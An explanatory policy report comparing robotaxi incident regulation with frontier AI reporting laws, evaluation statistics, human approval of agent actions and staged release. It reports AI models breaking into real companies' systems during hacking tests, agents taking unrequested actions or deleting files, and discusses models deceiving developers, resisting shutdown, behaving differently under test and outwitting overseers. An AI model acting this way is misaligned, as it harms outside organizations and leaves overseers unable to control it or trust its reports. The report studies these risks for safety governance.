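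The DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning it believes there is a substantial likelihood of a severe injury if the cars keep operating while it investigates. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has corrected the problem.

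The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall of their driving software, and a company must send the DMV its recall report the day it files with NHTSA. The power to suspend protects the public from a known defect, but it also gives a company a reason to delay filing until a fix is ready.

The California DMV can also immediately suspend a company for misrepresenting safety information. The DMV receives the full federal crash report, including any description that NHTSA withholds from the public at the company's request. NHTSA's crash-reporting order is due to run only until April 2028, but California's rules will keep the same reporting duties in place if NHTSA drops it.

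### What AI developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows such a risk has materially increased, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. The threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's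 *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this threshold high and notes that it is unclear what consequences will follow from a report.

A report can be very short. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether the event involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer "may" amend its report if it later learns more, but a robotaxi company must update its report of a serious crash.

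The public sees almost nothing of these reports. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Starting in January 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help someone do it again. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing what a report leaves out. If Cruise's first report had been published alongside the news that its car had dragged a woman, people could have seen that the report omitted the dragging.

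New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and asks for the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The deadline is only 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists penalties, including for false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts SB 53's maximum at $1 million per violation.

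The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the leading frontier models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must also send the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release, but the code doesn't require the office's approval to release the model.

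The code asks for much more than California does. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to describe the resulting harm, the people affected and the chain of events, among other things, and calls for updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reporting doesn't count as admitting fault, which should make companies less reluctant to report. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warns that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear, so a company has some room to decide that an incident wasn't serious.

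| Rules | What companies must report | How soon | What the public sees | How officials can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, robotaxis | Crashes with damage or injury | 5 days, or the next month for lesser crashes | Most of each report | Fines, investigations and recalls |
| California, robotaxis | The same crashes, police notices and stranded cars | As above for crashes; 24 or 72 hours for notices; quarterly for stranded cars | The rules don't promise publication | Limits on fleet, place, weather or hours; suspension |
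| California and New York, AI | Critical safety incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | In California, a yearly summary without names | Fines |
| European Union, AI | Serious incidents | 2 days for the most urgent | No routine publication of incident reports | Fines; orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

California's emergency office can review an incident report and send it to other officials, but SB 53 doesn't let it restrict a model the way the DMV can bar a robotaxi from a particular type of road. The EU can restrict access to a model, and its maximum fine is much higher, at 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, that is €300 million.

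### What Washington can do

A White House executive order in late 2025 proposed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and in October 2026 a federal override was still a proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress would override some state AI laws.

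California can let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own if the federal one is at least as strict. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* explains that New York's new office can also approve federal rules as an alternative.

In 2026, the federal government used both a voluntary program and export controls, a power it had for another purpose. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

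Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is licensing in practice. The description fits, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days will probably treat a request as an order. The episode also shows that the government can quickly withdraw a frontier model, at least one that runs on its developer's servers.

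California's DMV can act just as fast against a robotaxi, but its rules state what it must find before acting, what limits it can impose and how a company can challenge them. The Trump administration, by contrast, was still refusing in early November to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, outsiders can't judge whether officials are stopping the right models, and developers can't easily prepare the evidence that would satisfy those officials.

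### When a test reached real companies

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

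Other developers had similar incidents, including the one in which an OpenAI model got into Hugging Face's systems. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed Gemini entered three companies' systems.

On a plain reading, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to report these four incidents if nobody was hurt. Without an injury, a report would have been required only if the damage was catastrophic or the models had deceived Anthropic itself. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers without injuring anyone is therefore much like a robotaxi that drives among road workers without hitting them. Both have done something their developers should have prevented and that could go much worse next time, but neither incident meets the definition that triggers a report.

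The EU's code comes closer, because it has a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less certain whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the law's reach, and some argue that its research exemption covers such tests. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic intended to run a simulation but ended up testing in the real world, so either description could fit. The US crash order avoids this problem for robotaxis, because it covers prototypes as soon as they are on a public road.

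The AI Office acted before the legal question was settled. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had decided that the companies' voluntary disclosures weren't enough.

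*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the European Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

Anthropic's disclosures were much more candid than Cruise's. The company described its models' behavior as misaligned when it could have blamed only the faulty configuration. The AI Office was still right to ask for more, because Anthropic had chosen what to investigate and publish, and a regulator can't tell from a voluntary account whether something important is missing.

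### Would these rules catch an omission like Cruise's?

Cruise reported its October 2023 crash to NHTSA on time but left out that the car had dragged a woman 20 feet. NHTSA's crash-reporting order already prohibited leaving out such details. A longer deadline would have made the omission harder to excuse, because Cruise's engineers worked out what had happened within hours. But NHTSA would have known less in the first few days, when Cruise's other cars were still driving with the same software.

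The order's weakness is that it relies on a form the company fills in and doesn't require video or sensor data with each report. The duty to update a report doesn't help much either, because it applies only to new information, and Cruise already knew about the dragging. NHTSA had the full video on the first day, but only because Cruise chose to send it, and the written report still stayed wrong for a month. So an agency also needs staff who compare reports with the evidence.

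California would probably catch the omission sooner today, but its rules still have a gap. When the DMV asks for more evidence about a crash, the rules mention camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the collision, which would miss the dragging because the Cruise car began dragging the woman about two seconds after it hit her. The department can also ask for a full description and video of the whole incident, but someone has to think to ask. If the DMV discovers that a company misrepresented a crash, it can suspend the permit the same day, which is a strong deterrent and much stronger than NHTSA's daily fine.

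Regulators would be least likely to catch such an omission under SB 53. Suppose a developer reports that it lost control of a model during a test and that one person was hurt, but omits that the model kept operating for an hour after staff tried to shut it down. The report could contain all four required items and still leave out the most important fact. The law prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the emergency office would have little to compare the report with. New York's deadline of three days, rather than 15, wouldn't solve this, because a company can omit facts from a report however soon it is due.

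On paper, the EU has the best rules for finding such an omission. Under the code, incident reports should cover the chain of events and the resulting harm, and the AI Office can demand documents and access to the model. It can also fine a company under the AI Act for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. A developer that left out the extra hour would risk a large fine, even if the original incident broke no rule. But the office would still have to suspect that something was missing.

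Officials had reason to suspect Cruise because firefighters had lifted the car off the woman and a local politician was saying publicly that it had dragged her. AI incidents may have no such witnesses. A hacked company might notice an intrusion without knowing which model was responsible or what else the model had done. The developer's own staff and any outside evaluators with access to its records are best placed to notice a gap in its account. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that it doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation.

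## Which robotaxi lessons carry over to frontier models?

People have compared robotaxis with language models since at least 2023. That August, a Cruise car's collision with a fire truck prompted the essay *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, which used self-driving cars to illustrate problems common to AI products once many ordinary people use them. A year later, *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* (Lee, 2024) argued that a productive safety debate "needs to get specific."

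In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber. They think safety helped determine which companies succeeded, though four companies are too few to prove it. They also point out that people can usually tell when a car has caused harm, so the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media does. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

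Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Advancements in Self-Driving Cars*, rejects the comparison for the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz writes that society would recover even if every Waymo suddenly accelerated and crashed. But if an AI more intelligent than its makers failed, nobody might be able to correct the failure, so the makers would have to get the AI right the first time.

These writers have different failures in mind. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its developer can fix the fault and watch for it to happen again, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, a fix comes too late. A lesson from robotaxis may apply to one kind of failure but not the other.

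### Fix the targets before seeing the results

Waymo's staff set or reconfirm their targets before evaluating a new version. Before testing a model, an AI developer could likewise record which scores would block its release and how staff will calculate them.

How a failure rate is calculated matters as much as the target set for it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models on 90 shared prompts, using 9,000 responses from each model, and counted failures in three ways. The narrowest definition included only harmful responses, a broader one added responses that failed to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. Gemma, a Google model, failed to refuse 14.14% of the time but produced almost no gibberish, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. A developer that chose the definition after seeing these numbers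 could leave out whichever category made its model look worst.

Suppose a model is slightly too dangerous to release, and staff have five defensible ways to score it. If each has an independent 20% chance of making the model look acceptable, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The model can then pass without anyone cheating if staff simply find a favorable method more convincing.

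AI developers can reasonably object that they often don't know what to measure until the model exists. A new model may have an ability that no existing test covers, or do so well on an old test that the score is no longer informative. That is a good reason to add tests late, but not to relax targets. A developer could let staff tighten a requirement at any time but require a published explanation for any change that makes release easier. With that adjustment, the lesson applies to AI models almost unchanged.

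### Limit uses and scale at release

Waymo limits where a new version may drive and how many miles the fleet may cover. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea of an operating domain from cars to general-purpose AI, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

A harmful use of a model can look exactly like a harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The email could be for marketing or for phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up passwords, and the model may have no way to tell which. A developer therefore can't restrict a model to well-intentioned uses, but it can restrict what the model does, for instance by letting an agent spend up to $50 but not send bank transfers, or edit documents but not delete backups.

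Capping the number of users works well against accidents, because a release to 1% of users causes roughly 1% as many. It works less well against deliberate misuse. Suppose a model would have 100 million users, one in a million of whom wants to use it for a serious attack. Releasing it to a random 1% of them would cut the expected number of attackers from 100 to one, but would still leave a 63% chance of letting in at least one. Attackers may also try harder than other people to get early access. For abilities that one person could use to do enormous harm, a developer needs to check who its first users are as well as cap their number.

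### Measure the human safeguard before relying on it

Uber relied on safety drivers without measuring how often they were distracted. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that AI safety as now practiced "makes the model secure, not the system safe." For an AI agent, the system often includes a person who must approve its actions, and researchers have begun to measure how well this approval works.

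Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% got through.

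Other participants wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, require the system to ask first or forbid it. This group did worst, letting through 60% of unrequested actions. Most of their rules required the system to ask, and when it did, they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

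These figures reflect more than carelessness, since the participants had no money or files of their own at stake and some may have liked what the agent proposed. But more than a third of the agent's actions were unrequested, which gave people unusually frequent reminders to pay attention. In ordinary use, such actions would probably be rarer and people more complacent.

If a developer expected users to stop 99% of unrequested actions but they stopped only 60%, as in Yan's group that approved actions one at a time, 40% would get through instead of 1%, or 40 times as many.

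Many users have stopped reviewing actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically. Some of these users had turned on a "YOLO mode" that approves everything, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt lacked information users needed. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the program contains to run.

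Even a careful user may not have enough information to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that this information may not be in the action itself. Suppose an agent asks to copy a customer list into a spreadsheet, and an hour later asks to share the spreadsheet with a contractor. Each request looks reasonable, but approving both gives the contractor the customers' details.

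Approval rates can also make oversight look worse than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. A developer should therefore measure how many harmful actions take effect, whether users try to stop them by refusing approval or by interrupting the agent. It could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions among the agent's real actions and count how many go through.

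*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing more clearly what an action would do and whether the user could undo it. A developer could use the same planted actions to test whether clearer prompts help. Uber had to review hours of video, but the developer could collect the results automatically. The lesson carries over very well, and Yan's results suggest that developers need it.

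### Judge rare, severe failures apart from averages

After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Cruise's leadership justified keeping the fleet on the road partly by citing "overall driving and safety records," according to Koopman. Waymo's good average likewise didn't show how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes. In a 2024 talk, Koopman called being better than human drivers overall "only a starting point."

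An average can hide even more in a test of an AI model. Suppose testers send a model 100,000 harmful requests, 100 of which ask for help with dangerous pathogens. If the model answers all 100 of those and refuses the rest, its refusal rate is 99.9%. A developer that reported only this figure would make the model look extremely safe.

Separating the results by category leaves much less evidence about each one. If the model had instead refused all 100 pathogen requests, we could conclude from the 3/r rule only that it answers fewer than about 3% of such requests. With dozens of categories, a safe model would also miss some targets by chance.

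AI developers can collect more evidence about a specific danger much more easily than robotaxi companies can. To test how its cars handle lane closures, Waymo would have to close lanes and send cars past them, whereas an AI developer can run thousands of pathogen questions overnight, although it may need experts to judge the answers. Separate criteria for each danger also matter more for AI because the possible harms vary so widely in size. A robotaxi crash might kill a few people, while California's definition of an AI catastrophe starts at 50 deaths.

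### Treat a fix as unproven until field data support it

Waymo updated its software after its cars entered closed freeway lanes, but more cars entered closed lanes that fall. The fault in Cruise's software has also recurred elsewhere. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier and tried to pull over with the barrier hooked onto it, scraping five parked vehicles. Bauranov also found that in the two years after the Cruise crash, robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He wants robotaxi companies to learn from one another's crashes, as the aviation industry does.

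AI developers face the same problem when they train a model to stop making a mistake or block a prompt that got around its safeguards. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), researchers added a rule to a coding agent's instructions after each of nine types of error, and saw no repeats in 74 later opportunities. They warned that this didn't guarantee a permanent fix. Based on those 74 opportunities, the repeat rate for all nine types together is probably below 4%, but for one type that had only six opportunities, it could be as high as 39%.

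Waiting for field data makes little sense when a single failure could be catastrophic. Field data can also mislead if attackers adapt to a fix. A month with few reported incidents may mean that the fix worked, or that attackers have switched to a method the developer hasn't noticed.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by installing a fix immediately but keeping the temporary restriction it is meant to replace. For ordinary mistakes, the developer can lift the restriction once enough real use shows that the fix works. For severe misuse, it should ask people who haven't seen the fix to try to defeat it before lifting the restriction. The lesson applies fully to frequent, recoverable failures, but for catastrophic ones the developer has to rely mostly on hard testing instead of field data.

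### Disclose the worst fact first

Cruise told officials about the first impact in detail but didn't volunteer that its car had then dragged the woman. The company had a crisis plan, but staff found it "too manually intensive" and soon departed from it, according to Koopman.

The first sentence of any report to a regulator should give the worst thing the company knows or reasonably suspects. This simple rule would have been easier to follow at midnight. A developer might write, for example, that its model entered three outside systems and that staff don't yet know whether it copied anything. Details of the faulty configuration can come later.

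Early information can be wrong. Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as minor, and a company can also exaggerate a failure before it has the facts. Technical details could also help an attacker. A company can still disclose the outcome, state how confident it is, and withhold the method. The rule may also increase the company's legal exposure, so its lawyers will be tempted to soften it.

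Developers can apply this lesson without new science. It matters more for frontier models than for robotaxis because there may be no witness to contradict the developer, but that also makes it hard to enforce.

### Where the comparison weakens

Most differences between cars and AI models are differences of degree, as the table shows.

| Difference | Frontier AI models | Milder form in robotaxis |
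|---|---|---|
| No agreed unit of exposure | Developers could count messages, tasks, hours or actions | A mile on a freeway isn't equivalent to a mile past a school |
| No human benchmark for most uses | Few records show how often people make the same mistakes | Human crash records are incomplete |
| Users who try to cause harm | People search for prompts that defeat safeguards | People sometimes obstruct or tamper with cars |
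| Harm before release | Staff may give an unreleased model powerful access | Test cars drive among the public |
| No recall | Nobody can withdraw every downloaded copy | A company can ground its fleet, but a car may be hard to reach if its connection fails |
| Copied flaws | The same flaw can affect millions of sessions | Several cars can enter the same closed lane |
| Recognizing tests | A model may behave differently when it detects a test | Engineers may tune a car to familiar tests |
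| Failures too rare or large to learn from | One failure could be catastrophic | Deaths are too rare to measure before launch |

Without a common unit, developers can easily choose a flattering one. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one session out of 1,000 and takes 400 actions per session, its developer can just as accurately report one mistake per 400,000 actions. Slotkin notes that a fair comparison of self-driving cars needs total miles, crashes, where the cars drove, and data on human drivers in the same areas. Nobody has comparable data on human assistants against which to judge an agent that manages email.

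Flaws also spread much faster in frontier models than in robotaxi fleets. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which leaves self-driving cars out of its proposals, describes AI systems as "infinitely scalable and replicable." A robotaxi company has to buy and equip every car it adds, which slows the spread of a fault even if managers are impatient. An AI developer can give a new model to millions of people in a day, so it has to limit its own rollout if it wants the protection of gradual growth.

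If a model could do damage while it is used only inside the company, a threshold that applies only at public release comes too late, and safety work needs to begin earlier. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They point out that planes are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test planes don't crash. They want developers to consider possible harms before choosing how to design and train a model, and to keep the safety case up to date until the model is retired.

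Catastrophic risks are the hardest to assess from operating experience. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a safety objective that requires a model to have less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/r rule, showing this from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. A developer would instead have to explain why the model can't cause the event or why safeguards would prevent it, and nobody could check the resulting probability against an operating record.

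Whether robotaxi methods help with such catastrophes depends on whether small failures come before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think they generally will, because companies won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has performed reliably on less important ones. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. Mowshowitz worries about a system that could outwit its overseers. If it behaved well until it had enough power to do great harm, its good record at each stage of a release would be falsely reassuring.

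The break-ins during hacking tests in 2026 show that warnings sometimes come early. Staged release is therefore worthwhile for the most capable models, but a good record in the early stages isn't enough to justify the later ones, because warnings may not always come early.

### What 10,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests that accurately represent how people will use a model, and the model never fails. By the 3/r rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the model 10 million times a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce 3,000 failures a day:

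10,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 3,000.

This is an upper limit, and the true number may be much lower. If the model fails once in 100,000 uses, it has about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and it will then fail about 100 times a day. The developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the model fails less than once a day.

Whether 100 failures a day is acceptable depends on what they are. It might be tolerable if the failures are confusing answers, but not if the model is deleting people's records. A developer therefore needs a separate calculation for each type of failure.

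The calculation also depends on the tests being representative. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so engineers use the operating domain to decide what their tests must cover. A general-purpose model has no such clear boundary. Even reordering the words in a prompt can change a language model's reply, as Cummings observed in IEEE Spectrum.

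When attackers are looking for failures, a developer can't assume that its tests represent real use. A strange prompt might always defeat the model's safeguards, but ordinary users would type it less than once in a billion requests, so it almost certainly wouldn't appear in 10,000 tests that represent ordinary use. If an attacker found it and posted it online, 50,000 people could use it the next day. The calculated limit of 3,000 failures would then be wrong, even though the arithmetic was correct.

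Developers can learn more from each test than whether the model passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a dangerous response, even when the model had refused that prompt in testing. It then tracked how that probability rose among the riskiest prompts and projected the trend to many more prompts.

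To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that 1 in 100 has at least a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous response, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 chance. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the riskiest prompt's chance of producing a dangerous response, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here it falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. Two more drops of one third bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have about a 1.7% chance of producing a dangerous response. An attacker who repeated that prompt 180 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous response.

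A pass-or-fail test of the same 1,000 prompts would probably have found nothing. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but not to set a precise threshold.

Like the simpler calculation, the forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Real attackers adapt to the model's replies, but Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it. To test for severe misuse, developers therefore need skilled people to try to defeat the safeguards.

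### A sample set of release conditions

The illustrative conditions below are for an imaginary agent that handles customers' email, files and small purchases and runs only on its developer's servers. All the numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to justify each one.

| Subject | Illustrative condition |
|---|---|
| Targets | Staff record all targets and scoring methods before testing. They may tighten them later, but must publish and explain any loosening. |
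| Permitted actions | The agent may spend up to $50 per purchase. It can't transfer money, change passwords or delete backups. |
| Ordinary mistakes | The agent completes 30,000 realistic tasks, with nobody supervising it, without one unauthorized purchase or permanent deletion. |
| Severe misuse | Outside experts spend 1,000 hours trying to obtain serious help with weapons or hacking. One repeatable success blocks release. |
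| Human approval | In trials with ordinary customers, at least 95% of 1,000 planted harmful actions don't take effect. |
| Internal use | The same limits on the agent's access apply to staff from the first day they use it. |
| First release | Identified customers give the agent at most 100,000 tasks a day for 30 days. |
| Expansion | The limit rises tenfold if the measured rate of mistakes stays within its target and no severe failure occurs. |
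| Fixes | A function that failed stays off until the agent passes 3,000 new variations of the failure that its engineers haven't seen. |
| Disclosure | The developer tells regulators and affected customers the worst known or suspected outcome within 24 hours. |
| Expiry | Approval ends when the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or finds that it has become more capable than the tests allowed for. |

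The expiry condition adapts an idea from Buhl and colleagues. Their sample safety case allows for some improvement in a model's abilities after testing and requires a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. Better tools or prompts can make a model more capable even if its weights stay the same.

The limit on tasks follows from the test of ordinary mistakes. If the agent completes 30,000 tasks without a mistake, it probably makes fewer than one per 10,000 tasks. At 100,000 tasks a day, that means at most about 10 mistakes a day. If customers stopped 95% of these, one would take effect every two days. More could take effect, because a misleading web page that fools the agent might also fool the customer.

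After 30 days, the developer would have results from up to 3 million tasks, easily enough to measure ordinary mistakes, but it would have learned very little about catastrophes. For catastrophic risk, the decision would still depend on the outside experts and on the argument that the agent lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards contain them.

Skilled testers often find some way around a model's safeguards, so the condition on severe misuse applies only to serious help that they can obtain repeatedly. The developer would have to define "serious" before testing began. The condition might still block the release of a very useful product for months, but the developer could offer a version without the dangerous ability in the meantime.

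Human approval would probably be the first condition to fail. Participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action stopped only 60% of the unrequested ones, though deliberately harmful actions might be easier to spot. If better prompts couldn't raise that figure to 95%, the developer would have to prohibit the riskiest actions instead of asking customers to approve them.
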